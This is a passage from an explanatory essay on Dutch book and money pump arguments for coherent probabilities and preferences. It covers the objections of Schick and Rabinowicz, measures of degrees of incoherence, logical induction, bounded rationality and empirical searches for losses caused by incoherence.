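Pruss (2014) questions the prices in the rain example. Instead of multiplying the prize by its probability, the agent might weigh her possible gain and loss from each purchase. If she buys the rain ticket for 60 cents, she gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 if it doesn't, and she gives each a probability of 0.6. Her expected gain is 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents, so she refuses. By this calculation, she will pay at most 50 cents for each ticket, and at that price the two tickets together pay back exactly what they cost. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing Brian Hedden, the usual pricing rule already assumes that the probabilities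 of a proposition and its negation add up to one, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

Even if Pruss's doubt is justified, some incoherent agents can still be exploited. Suppose someone gives each horse in a three-horse race a 0.4 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of losing. Both methods of calculating give her a price of 40 cents a ticket, so she pays $1.20 for three tickets, one on each horse, and gets back $1 whichever horse wins.

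The trader also needs her to buy and sell at the same price. Someone wary of Ellsberg's unknown urn might pay no more than 45 cents for a ticket on either colour and sell one for no less than 55 cents. If he sells her both tickets, she pays at most 90 cents for a certain dollar, and if he buys both from her, she receives at least $1.10 and owes a dollar. He therefore can't exploit her caution about the unknown odds, as long as she can decline to trade at prices in between.

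### Schick's objection

The most disputed assumption is that she judges trades one at a time. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out that a person caught in a money pump can see what is happening and stop. She need not behave as if she "wore blinders". Likewise, she may find 60 cents reasonable for either rain ticket and still notice that the pair costs $1.20 and returns a dollar.

A trader who keeps his plan secret can take money from anybody, including a perfectly coherent agent, because he knows more than his customer. So the loss reveals a fault in the customer's preferences only if she knows about every offer in advance.

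Suppose the shopper does know, and plans by backward induction. She works out what she would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and continues back to the first. At the last offer she would be holding the pear, and would pay a cent for the apple. If she accepts the middle offer, then, she ends up with the apple, three cents poorer. If she refuses it, she keeps the quince and has paid only one cent. She prefers a quince to an apple, so she would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between keeping the apple and having the quince for a cent. She takes the quince and makes no more trades, so she ends up with a fruit she likes better than the one she started with.

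### A trader who keeps coming back

Rabinowicz had accepted this defence himself, but in 1997 he found a pump that defeats it. The trader again visits three times, and the shopper again knows everything in advance. This time, however, a refusal does not end the dealing. If she turns down a swap, he makes the same offer on his next visit. Her final position therefore depends only on how many swaps she accepts:

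- none: the apple, with all her money;
- one: the quince, a cent poorer;
- two: the pear, two cents poorer;
- three: the apple, three cents poorer.

Because the fees are small, she prefers each position on the list to the one above it. But she also prefers making no swaps to making three, since she ends up with the apple either way and would pay fees for the three swaps.

On the last visit, one more swap will get her a fruit she prefers, no matter how many swaps she has already made. No further offers will follow, so she accepts.

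On the middle visit, she knows she will accept on the last one. If she has made no swaps yet, she will end up with the quince after one swap if she refuses now, or the pear after two if she accepts. She prefers the pear, so she accepts. If she has already made one swap, she will end up with the pear if she refuses, or the apple if she accepts. She prefers the apple, so she accepts in this case too.

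On the first visit, she knows she will accept twice more. If she refuses now, she will end up with the pear and have paid two cents. If she accepts, she will end up with the apple and have paid three. She prefers apples to pears by more than a cent, so she accepts.

She foresees all this, yet she makes all three swaps and pays three cents for her own apple. She would rather make no swaps, but refusing the first offer wouldn't achieve that, because she would still accept the later ones. Rabinowicz shows that the same reasoning works for circles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the fees stay too small to reverse a preference.

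The weak point is the agent's trust in herself. To decide on the opening visit, she has to predict what she would do after refusing, and by her own reasoning refusing would be irrational. Having acted irrationally once, she might do it again. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a different sequence of offers, each of which ends the dealing if she accepts it:

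- pay a cent and keep the apple;
- if she refuses, swap the apple for the pear, free of charge;
- if she refuses again, swap the apple for the quince, also free.

If she reached the quince offer, she would accept it, because she prefers a quince to an apple. She would therefore treat the pear offer as a choice between the pear and the quince, and take the pear. That makes the opening offer a choice between the pear and the apple less a cent. She prefers the apple less a cent, so she pays a cent to keep an apple she could have kept for free. She never has to assume that she would choose sensibly after making a mistake.

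If paying one more cent never reverses the agent's preferences, however much she would already be paying, a longer chain of offers costs her far more. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a chain in which she pays $1,000,000.02 at the start, because each step back from the final offer adds another cent to the payment.

### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a resolute agent could escape such traps. She looks over all the outcomes she could reach, picks one and follows the plan that leads to it, even when a later offer tempts her. A resolute shopper could decide to end up with the quince and then turn down the pear. But she must first pick from all the outcomes, and for each one there is another she prefers. Rabinowicz allows that she might still find one worth choosing, because a preference between two options need not settle what to choose from four, but if she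 finds none, being resolute won't help her.

Rabinowicz also denies that rationality requires resolve, which he sees as a useful form of self-control that people have in different degrees. He imagines a married couple who share their possessions but trade separately. The wife prefers a quince to an apple and an apple to a pear, and the husband prefers a pear to a quince. A trader lets her swap the apple for the quince, then him the quince for the pear, then her the pear for the apple, and charges for each swap. The couple have paid to end up with the apple they started with, although neither has circular preferences and each swap made sense to the person who made it. Rabinowicz thinks a person who can't bind her later self is in much the same position. The comparison is imperfect because the husband and wife want different things, while the shopper's preferences stay the same throughout.

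His other example makes it harder to treat exploitability as proof of irrationality. Suppose an agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability at every moment, but she fears that somebody will mislead her overnight. She gives a 1/5 chance to waking up only half confident that her party won yesterday's election, and she thinks the true chance that it won would be 3/4 in that case. This evening, a trader sells her two tickets. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if she wakes up half confident. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if her party won, with a full refund unless she wakes up half confident. Both prices are fair given her current probabilities. If she does wake up half confident, the trader buys the second ticket back for $10, which she will then consider fair. She gains $4 on the first ticket and loses $5 on the second, so she loses $1 overall. If she doesn't wake up half confident,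 she also loses $1, because the first ticket pays nothing and the second is refunded.

She could refuse this evening's tickets, but if the trader persists, he will offer her the same bad deal in the morning. A small bonus on each bet is enough to make her take them all. Her evening beliefs still seem sensible for someone who expects to be misled. The converse theorem does not apply here, since it covers only bets at one fixed set of prices. Rabinowicz concludes that even agents with foresight can suffer a sure loss over time, but that this does not prove they are irrational. Accepting a sure loss all at once would prove it, but anyone who can add up the prices will avoid that.

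### A practical harm or a symptom

If exploitability matters because the agent will lose money, the argument has little force for someone who lives alone on an island or never bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ways an incoherent agent might avoid losses, such as meeting only honest traders, keeping away from clever ones, or refusing to trade. Theorems about possible bets can't show how much real people lose through their inconsistencies, which is an empirical question.

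The harm is more credible when the agent is forced to bet. Suppose she must post prices on a set of propositions, and her opponent chooses which side to take and how much to stake. If she cares only about money and he plays to win, she should post coherent prices. But it does not follow that she should have coherent beliefs. Suppose one of the propositions is a mathematical conjecture, and she knows it can be either proved or refuted but not which. If she posts a price of 0.5, she is certain to lose, because her opponent can work out the answer and bet accordingly. If she guesses 0 or 1, she might be right. She may therefore do best to post a guess even though she reasonably remains undecided.

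The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who introduced the Dutch book in 1926, seems to have objected to incoherence for a reason other than exploitation. He wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, her choices would depend on the form in which she was offered the options, "which would be absurd". He mentioned the cunning bettor only after making this point. Brian Skyrms, in *Coherence* (1987), follows Ramsey and warns against using the bettor to frighten people into obeying the laws.

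On this reading, the sure loss is a symptom of valuing one thing in two ways. The agent values a dollar at a dollar, but she values the two rain tickets, which together amount to a dollar, at $1.20. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this divided-mind inconsistency. The trader profits by selling her the dollar as two tickets and buying it back as a dollar. On Armendt's view, the rarity of cunning bettors doesn't answer the argument, because the bettor only illustrates a fault the agent already has. Someone alone on the island who puts 0.6 on rain and 0.6 on no rain is just as inconsistent as a gambler with the same beliefs. But he adds that the fault may be minor and that other considerations can outweigh it. For example, if somebody pays the agent well enough to stay inconsistent, she may have good reason to do so.

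Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, wanted to explain what is wrong with incoherent beliefs without appealing to preferences. He imagines beings who have beliefs about the world but want nothing. If one of them were more confident of rain than of "rain or snow", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, even though it would never bet and had no preferences that could clash. He argues that a degree of belief marks certain bets as fair, whether or not anyone wants to make them. If a set of beliefs marks several bets as fair that together guarantee a loss, we can tell that the beliefs are defective without checking them against the world.

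The symptom reading also has difficulties. Someone with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but not both. She is not valuing one thing in two ways, because the second bet would leave her without the bus fare. The diagnosis works only if the two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values, which is reasonable for small stakes but doubtful for large ones. Some breaches of the laws also don't involve two valuations. Someone who is 95% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, not having heard that it has been proved, has made a single judgement about a single proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects to Christensen that beliefs alone do not make any bet fair, since fairness depends on what the money is worth to the bettor as well. The flaw may then lie in the combination of her beliefs and her values, which is a narrower conclusion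 than the defect in belief that he set out to find.

### What to do on discovering that one is incoherent

Even if the agent with the rain tickets accepts all this, AI Impacts lists several conditions that must hold before the threat of loss could change her. She has to notice the inconsistency, and the danger has to be serious enough to deserve her attention. She has to respond by wanting to be coherent, when she might instead decide that the loss was fine because each trade was. She also has to be able to change her own preferences. Even then, like the client with the lawsuit, she would know that her numbers are inconsistent but not which of them to change.

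She remains exploitable as long as she is even slightly incoherent. If she lowers both probabilities from 0.6 to 0.505, she will pay $1.01 for a certain dollar. This loss is much smaller, but the trader can raise the stakes and take $10,000 from her with a pair of million-dollar tickets. One can measure how incoherent she is, for instance by her largest sure loss per dollar staked, but de Finetti's result only distinguishes agents who are open to a Dutch book from those who are not.

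Full coherence would protect her from Dutch books but not from bad beliefs. If she assigned a probability of 0.01 to rain and 0.99 to no rain under a black sky, she would accept one cent for a ticket that will probably cost her a dollar.

Repairing one number can also create a new Dutch book. Suppose she also gives a probability of 0.6 that tomorrow's match will be cancelled, which she knows will happen if and only if it rains. If she lowers her probability of rain to 0.4 to fit her probability of no rain, it no longer matches her probability of cancellation. The trader can now sell her the cancellation ticket for 60 cents and buy the rain ticket from her for 40. To be safe, she has to make all her probabilities fit together, which a person with thousands of opinions about the weather, her work and her friends is unlikely to manage.

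## The axioms as an ideal to approximate

Nobody will ever make thousands of opinions fit together perfectly, so someone who finds a few inconsistencies among hers might wonder why she should fix them. In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda asked what an ideal can require of people who cannot reach it. He compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe makes a perfect cylinder, but a machinist can still use the specification to judge which parts are better, and it gives him a reason to want a better lathe.

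A machinist can measure how far a part is from a perfect cylinder, and knows that rounder parts work better. Treating coherence as a similar ideal requires a measure of how incoherent an agent is and a reason to think that less incoherent agents are better off. Finding a measure has proved easier than justifying that belief.

### Sure loss per dollar staked

A trader can take more from the same agent just by raising the stakes, so the size of her loss alone can't measure her incoherence. In work published from 2000 onwards, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane divided the loss by the amount staked. In one version, the stake is the total of the prizes on all the tickets, and the agent's degree of incoherence is the largest sure loss a trader can impose on her per dollar of prizes.

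Suppose she puts 0.6 on rain and 0.5 on no rain. The trader sells her both one-dollar tickets for $1.10, and she gets back a dollar. She loses 10 cents on $2 of prizes, so her degree of incoherence is 0.05. If an agent's numbers are too low, the trader buys instead. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek considers someone who puts 0.2 on heads and 0.2 on tails. The trader buys both tickets from him for 40 cents and collects a dollar. He loses 60 cents on $2 of prizes, so his degree of incoherence is 0.3.

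The same number is also the distance from the agent's prices to the nearest coherent prices, measured by the largest gap on any single ticket. For prices of 0.6 and 0.5, the nearest coherent prices are 0.55 and 0.45, and both gaps are 0.05. This equality holds for any finite set of opinions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof of this known result.

The easy half of the proof shows that the trader can't extract more than the distance. The agent's price for each ticket differs from the coherent probability, 0.55 or 0.45, by at most 5 cents per dollar of prize. Under those probabilities, the trader's average gain is therefore at most 5 cents per dollar. A profit he is certain to make can't exceed his average profit, so it has the same limit.

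The other half follows from a game between the trader and an opponent. The trader picks a package of bets with a total stake of $1, and the opponent picks the coherent probabilities used to value it, trying to make that value as low as possible. If the opponent moves second, he will put all the probability on the trader's worst outcome, so the trader's best result is his largest guaranteed profit. If the opponent moves first, the trader will put the whole dollar on the ticket whose price is furthest from the opponent's probability. The opponent therefore does best by choosing the coherent probabilities nearest to the agent's prices, and the trader earns the distance between the two. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't change the result, so the largest guaranteed profit equals this distance.

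Which of two agents is more incoherent can depend on how stakes are counted. Suppose one person gives 0.6 to both sides of a single question, another gives 0.55 to both sides of ten unrelated questions, and both are otherwise coherent. Per dollar of prizes, the first loses 10 cents and the second loses 5, so the first is twice as incoherent. But if the trader may stake up to a dollar on every ticket, he takes 20 cents from the first and a dollar from the second. The second way of counting seems closer to what people mean by "incoherent overall". Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares several candidate measures and argues that one sure-loss measure and a corresponding distance measure best capture overall incoherence.

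Computing the number is quick for a handful of related opinions. For large sets, even deciding whether it is zero is NP-complete, as Dragonevskiy notes, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Checking opinions in small groups is feasible but misses some faults. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo will each vote for one of two candidates, and someone puts 0.9 on each of three claims: Ann and Ben will vote differently, Ben and Cleo will vote differently, and Ann and Cleo will vote differently. She will find nothing wrong if she checks these opinions in pairs. But the three claims can't all be true, so a trader who sells her the three tickets for $2.70 will pay out at most $2.

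### Becoming more accurate in every outcome

A smaller sure loss is a modest benefit for someone who never meets a trader able to exploit her incoherence. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel connected the degree of incoherence to the accuracy of her beliefs, which she probably does care about.

The Brier score is a common measure of inaccuracy. It is the sum, over all claims, of the squared gap between the agent's probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores for several pairs of opinions about rain.

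| Rain / no rain | Sure loss per dollar | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

As the agent moves her probabilities for rain and no rain from 0.6 each towards 0.5 each, her sure loss shrinks and her accuracy improves whether or not it rains. On a graph with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of no rain on the other, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The ends of the line represent the two possible truths, rain and no rain. Her path from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) meets the line at a right angle, so every step brings her closer to both ends.

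De Bona and Staffel proved a general version in 2017. Given a measure of inaccuracy and the distance that belongs to it, an agent can move straight towards the coherent assignment closest to her own. If she goes any part of the way, her new opinions are less incoherent by that distance and more accurate in every possible outcome. In 2018 they showed that she can choose a path along which her exposure to Dutch books also falls.

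The result requires a measure of inaccuracy that meets four conditions. It must be continuous, and it must score each claim separately and add up the scores. It must be strictly proper, meaning that someone who thinks a claim has probability p expects p to score better than any other number. It must also be convex, so that each further step away from the truth adds at least as much inaccuracy as the step before. The Brier score meets all four conditions. The spherical score, another popular measure, is not convex, and philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable measure has to be.

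How the agent becomes less incoherent matters even more. If she jumps from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.2, she halves her sure loss, but her Brier score, which measures inaccuracy, nearly triples if the day stays dry. So a less incoherent person need not be more accurate. The jump does help in a weaker sense, because she now misses a smaller guaranteed gain in accuracy. At 0.6 and 0.6, she could have lowered her score by 0.02 whatever the weather by moving to 0.5 and 0.5. At 0.9 and 0.2, the largest guaranteed reduction is only 0.005. It is hard to see why this should matter to her if the day stays dry and her score is much worse.

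### Correcting one number at a time

People tend to revise their opinions one at a time. Suppose a good forecast supports probabilities of 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for no rain, while the agent still assigns 0.6 to each. She reads the forecast and raises her probability of rain to 0.8, but forgets to lower the other. A trader can now sell her the two tickets for $1.40, and her sure loss per dollar doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. Correcting one probability has made her easier to exploit. Economists call this the problem of the second best. When one condition for an optimum fails, satisfying more of the others can make things worse.

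She avoids the problem if she moves all her numbers together, each by the same fraction of the distance to a single coherent assignment. Halfway from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.2, her prices are 0.7 and 0.4, and her sure loss is 0.05. This method works for any coherent target. Her old prices were 0.1 away from the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5. The point halfway between that pair and her target is 0.65 and 0.35, which is also coherent, and her new prices are only 0.05 away from it. If she can change only one number at a time, the order matters. Lowering "no rain" to 0.2 first gives her 0.6 and 0.2, which are no more exploitable than her old prices.

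Improving accuracy in every outcome is harder. At 0.7 and 0.4, she scores better than before if it rains and worse if it doesn't. Moving toward 0.5 and 0.5 carries no such risk, but she can only do that by ignoring the forecast.

Her lopsided correction may not have been a mistake, either. If the chance of rain really is 0.8, raising the first number alone lowers her average Brier score from 0.52 to 0.48. This makes her more accurate on average but also more exploitable. Which matters more depends on whether she is about to bet with a trader or decide which coat to wear.

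### Sure loss and good decisions

Konek argues on similar grounds that sure loss is a poor measure of how useful an agent's beliefs are. Joshua, the man with 0.2 on heads and 0.2 on tails, knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His nearest coherent assignment is 0.5 and 0.5, which would be strange for him to believe because his evidence supports 0.2 and 0.8. Moving halfway towards 0.5 and 0.5 takes him to 0.35 and 0.35, while moving halfway towards 0.2 and 0.8 takes him to 0.2 and 0.5. Both moves cut his sure loss from 0.3 to 0.15, but given the real chances, his average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.545 after the first move and 0.41 after the second.

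The difference affects what he does. Say he can choose between

- F, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails;
- G, which costs him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails.

By the real chances, F is worth 3.8 on average and G is worth 4.6. G is the better choice for anyone whose probability of heads is below one third. When Joshua consults his 0.2 for heads, he picks G. After moving halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 he picks F, and he is worse off for having become less exploitable. (If he consults his number for tails, he picks F both before and after that move, so it doesn't help him there.)

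A coherent person can also decide worse than an incoherent one. Someone who gives 0.2 to heads and 0.794 to tails is open to a tiny Dutch book. But in every two-option bet on this coin, that person's choice is at least as good, by the real chances, as the choice of someone who gives 0.5 to each side, and it is sometimes better.

Konek still thinks approximation is worthwhile, but he would measure practical value by how far an agent's choices fall short of the best ones, averaged over the decisions she might face. Every incoherent agent has a coherent alternative that is certain to do better by this measure too. To show that a single small move can be certain to improve both accuracy and decisions, he has to assume that the two measures are sufficiently similar, which they may not be. If the spherical score measures accuracy and the logarithmic score, another standard choice, measures practical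 value, then no move towards coherence from credences of 0.9 and 0.2 is guaranteed to improve both. Konek does not fully defend the assumption.

### Inconsistency over time

New evidence can undo progress towards coherence. Suppose an agent knows that someone is drawing a ball from urn A, where 60% of the balls are red, or from urn B, where 40% are. She assigns a probability of 0.6 to urn A, 0.5 to urn B and 0.5 to a red ball. Bayes's rule is defined only for coherent probabilities, but she can apply the formula to each urn, multiplying her probability for the urn by the chance of the observed colour and dividing by 0.5. If the ball is red, she ends up with 0.72 and 0.40, and her sure loss on the two urns rises from 0.05 to 0.06. If it is black, she ends up with 0.48 and 0.60, and her sure loss falls to 0.04. Because updating can make an incoherent agent less coherent, Boris Babic concludes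 that comparisons between such agents depend too much on luck. De Bona and Staffel (2021) propose that an incoherent agent should avoid any plan for updating that increases the sure loss she could suffer from bets placed before and after the evidence arrives.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, worked out exactly how much a trader can take from an agent whose updates don't match its current predictions. In their special sense of the word, a model is "coherent" if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after seeing new data, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to that data.

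Suppose a weather program gives a 60% chance of rain on Saturday. On Friday it will take in a pressure reading, and its Friday forecasts, weighted by its own probabilities for the possible readings, average only 50%. Its owner has $110 and will buy or sell at whatever prices the program implies. The trader makes three deals with him:

- on Thursday, he sells the owner a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, for $60;
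- also on Thursday, he pays the owner $50 for a promise to hand over, on Friday, whatever such a ticket is then worth;
- on Friday, he buys an identical rain ticket from the owner at Friday's price.

If Friday's forecast is 70%, the owner pays $70 to keep his promise and receives $70 for the second ticket. The two rain tickets then cancel out. Whatever the forecast and the weather, he finishes with $100 and has lost one eleventh of his money.

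In general, the trader can take a fraction D/(1+D) of the owner's wealth. D is the total variation distance between the current prediction and the average later one, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here D is 0.1, so the fraction is 0.1/1.1, or one eleventh. Reason and colleagues proved that no set of bets of this kind can take more, provided that the owner always has enough money for the largest possible payments on everything he has sold. After Thursday's deals he has exactly $100 to cover a promise that might cost $100, so the trader can't raise the stakes further. Since D is never above 1, the trader can take at most half the owner's wealth.

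A sure loss of this kind doesn't establish that either prediction is unreasonable, just as it doesn't in Rabinowicz's example of the agent who fears being misled overnight. Reason and colleagues also tested whether the inconsistency does harm when nobody is betting. They simulated new data from each model's own predictions, updated the model, and compared the average shift in its predictions with how much the shift varied between simulations. A large average shift relative to the variation indicates incoherence in their sense.

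Refining the approximation within a single method made models both more consistent and more accurate, but across different kinds of model, the more accurate ones were not always more consistent. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, had the lowest error on seven of eight datasets. But on all five datasets that involved sorting cases into categories, TabPFN was at least ten times as inconsistent as a rival method that was generally less accurate.

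The inconsistency affected decisions. Reason and colleagues used models to choose which data to collect next, with two formulas that always agree for a consistent model. In one experiment, using the first formula with an approximate model led to worse choices than random selection, while using the second with the same model worked almost as well as exact Bayesian calculation. In another, with eight approximate models, the formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. More inconsistent models distorted the first formula more, but the degree of inconsistency did not predict how much harm a bad choice did, which depended on the model's accuracy.

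### A standard for reasoners who don't know all of mathematics

Every measure so far compares an agent with full coherence, which requires her to know every logical truth. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from 1+1=2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability then require her to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1+1=2, and she could only be that sure by calculating it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) replaced this standard with one that a computer program can fully meet, by keeping the trader but limiting his computing power.

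Their reasoner posts prices for mathematical claims every day, and a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. A slow process of deduction, such as a community of mathematicians publishing machine-checked proofs, keeps adding to the list of known theorems. A trader sees the prices and places orders. He must compute his orders efficiently, meaning that his computing time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

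Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof appears on day ten. A trader who buys one share a day has risked at most $5 by then, and from that day on he pays 50 cents for a share worth a dollar. He exploits the reasoner, in Garrabrant and colleagues' sense, because his possible losses are limited and his gains are not. To value his holdings, they consider every assignment of true and false that is consistent, by elementary logic, with the theorems proved so far. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. De Finetti's much stricter standard allowed no sure profit, however small, to a trader with unlimited computing power.

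Garrabrant and colleagues described a program and proved that it meets the criterion. The program simulates a growing collection of efficient traders, holds each to a budget, and combines their orders as if they came from a single trader. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. If the trader would buy a share at a low price and sell it at a high one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. If the trader would still buy at a dollar, it can't profit at that price, because no share pays more than a dollar. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the claims at once.

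This works only if the traders' orders change smoothly as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or above. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such abrupt strategies, and the program learns to price sentences like this one very close to 50 cents.

*Logical Induction* proves that if a reasoner meets the criterion, its price for each claim eventually settles down, since otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The prices it settles on obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1. The reasoner also learns patterns long before they are proved. Both *Logical Induction* and a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), give the intuition. If a pattern in mathematics could be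 spotted efficiently and the prices never came to reflect it, a trader could use the pattern to make unlimited money. So if the digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a remote digit is a 7. It also learns to keep the probabilities of incompatible claims from adding up to more than 1, even when it can't yet tell which of them is false.

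This guarantees little about the prices on any particular day. A trader exploits the reasoner only if his gains have no limit, so the criterion allows him to make a billion dollars and then stop. If the prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, the sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because traders can earn only a finite amount in a million days. So nobody can tell from today's prices whether the reasoner is any good. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how fast it learns are poor, that it uses its computing resources inefficiently, and that the algorithm is impractical.

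The algorithm also makes no decisions. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems, such as whether to take 40 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if some remote digit of π is even. Each hypothesis it considers is an efficient procedure that recommends an option and predicts the reward. Roughly, a rational agent in their sense tests every hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose predictions of high reward hold up. They proved that such an agent learns to value a ticket on an unpredictable digit at its average payoff, here about 50 cents, so it eventually chooses the ticket. Like Garrabrant and colleagues, they set no deadline for the learning, so an agent that took the 40 cents a million times first would still count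 as rational.

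## The view that limited agents need different rules

An agent that may make a million bad choices before it learns is little help to anyone with a deadline. The economist Herbert Simon complained that economic theory ignored deadlines. People and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate, and Simon wanted to know how they can choose well within those limits, a subject he called bounded rationality. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level in advance and taking the first option that meets it.

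Someone looking for a flat might take the first one she finds that costs under $1,500 a month and is within half an hour of her work. She will sometimes miss a better one she would have seen the next day. But she never has to rank all the flats in the city, and she would gain little from making sure such a ranking was transitive.

Some recorded violations of the axioms may come from limits of this kind. In a theory by Shubatt and Yang (2024), two options are harder to compare when each is much better than the other in some respect. This difficulty alone can produce several familiar anomalies, including choices in which people appear to distort probabilities.

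### Looking for the losses

If incoherence is as dangerous as the exploitation argument implies, there should be recorded cases of the harm it causes. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for such cases. Their definition of "coherence" is broader than the coherence axioms and includes rules of logic and the requirement that rewording a choice should not change the answer.

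They first searched the research literature. A search for money pumps and Dutch books involving transitivity found 107 articles, and none described a person who had been repeatedly exploited through circular preferences. Another search found 200 publications on the rule that adding a third option should not reverse a preference between the first two, but none showed that breaking the rule left anyone worse off. (Economists call this rule "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it is not the independence axiom.) Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, four tested whether the reversals cost people money.

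Arkes and colleagues also wrote to about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list, asking for cases where incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. Respondents named ten studies, only one of which seemed worth pursuing. In that study, participants placed hypothetical bets as if two events together were more likely than one of them alone.

A search like this can't show that incoherence is harmless, because almost none of the articles on preference reversals measured whether the reversals caused losses. Arkes and colleagues make the same point. Researchers may have thought the losses too obvious to test, or they may have tested for them, found nothing and not published.

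The four experiments that did test this are more informative. In a typical reversal, someone chooses lottery A, which offers a likely small prize, over lottery B, which offers an unlikely large one, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells her B for $5, swaps it for A, which she prefers, and buys A back for $3. She now has no ticket and is $2 poorer. In one experiment, 33% of choices were initially reversals. That rate halved after three rounds of such trading and fell below 5% after nine. In another, a group that faced unlimited trades went from 55 reversals to one after three trades. In a third, trading cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% but did not make reversals rarer.

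Incoherent people lost money, and most soon learned to avoid the losses. Arkes and colleagues take this as evidence that the losses don't last. But the result also supports the exploitation argument, because people became more coherent when incoherence cost them money.

### Losses that nobody records

A defender of the axioms can go further and argue that markets and institutions explain why the losses are so hard to find. If a few rounds of trading teach most people to avoid these losses, anyone who often deals with traders will have dropped the expensive habits before researchers study them. Auditors would notice a firm that kept paying to buy back the same item, and cooling-off periods protect shoppers even if they don't know the axioms. Institutions can also help people with choices that are too hard for them. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives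 Uncertainty*, reports that particular market designs seem extremely effective at this.

A reviewer of the article by Arkes and colleagues made a related point, that many financial analysts make their living from opportunities that incoherent investors create. Arkes and colleagues replied that costly mistakes in markets are not necessarily incoherent. Stock returns vary with the weather, for example, and an investor who buys more on sunny days may lose money without breaking any coherence rule. This is a fair answer about financial markets, but testing the broader claim about institutions would require comparing people who have institutional protection with people who don't.

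Losses can also go unnoticed because no trader collects them. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine facing two decisions at once:

- gain $240 for certain, or take a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- lose $750 for certain, or take a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. Most people therefore followed a dominated strategy, a plan worse by their own preferences than another they could have followed. Nobody had used a money pump against them, so a search for money pumps would not find this loss.

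They mistakenly treated each decision as if the other did not exist, which economists call narrow bracketing. This is common. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 68% to 78% of experimental participants as narrow bracketers and only 6% to 13% as considering their decisions together.

### Breaking a rule for a good reason

Arkes and colleagues also argue that sensible behaviour can require incoherence. They use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest is passed a fruit basket with one apple left and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. Adding an apple therefore reverses his choice between an apple and nothing, though his manners are consistent.

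The usual defence is that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two. Described that way, his choices no longer conflict. The Allais answers can be defended in the same way, by distinguishing two kinds of "nothing", and both defences have the same drawback.

A biological example of circular choices is harder to dismiss as etiquette. Houston, McNamara and Steer modelled an animal trying to survive the winter without starving or meeting a predator. Over a wide range of energy reserves, its best policy is to choose feeding patch B over A, C over B, and A over C. A defender of the axioms can again remove the circle by describing the options more fully. The patch the animal passes up today remains available if its luck changes, so choosing A with C as a fallback differs from choosing A with B as a fallback. But the animal then has to compare whole futures instead of patches,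 which is much more work.

### Choices that interact

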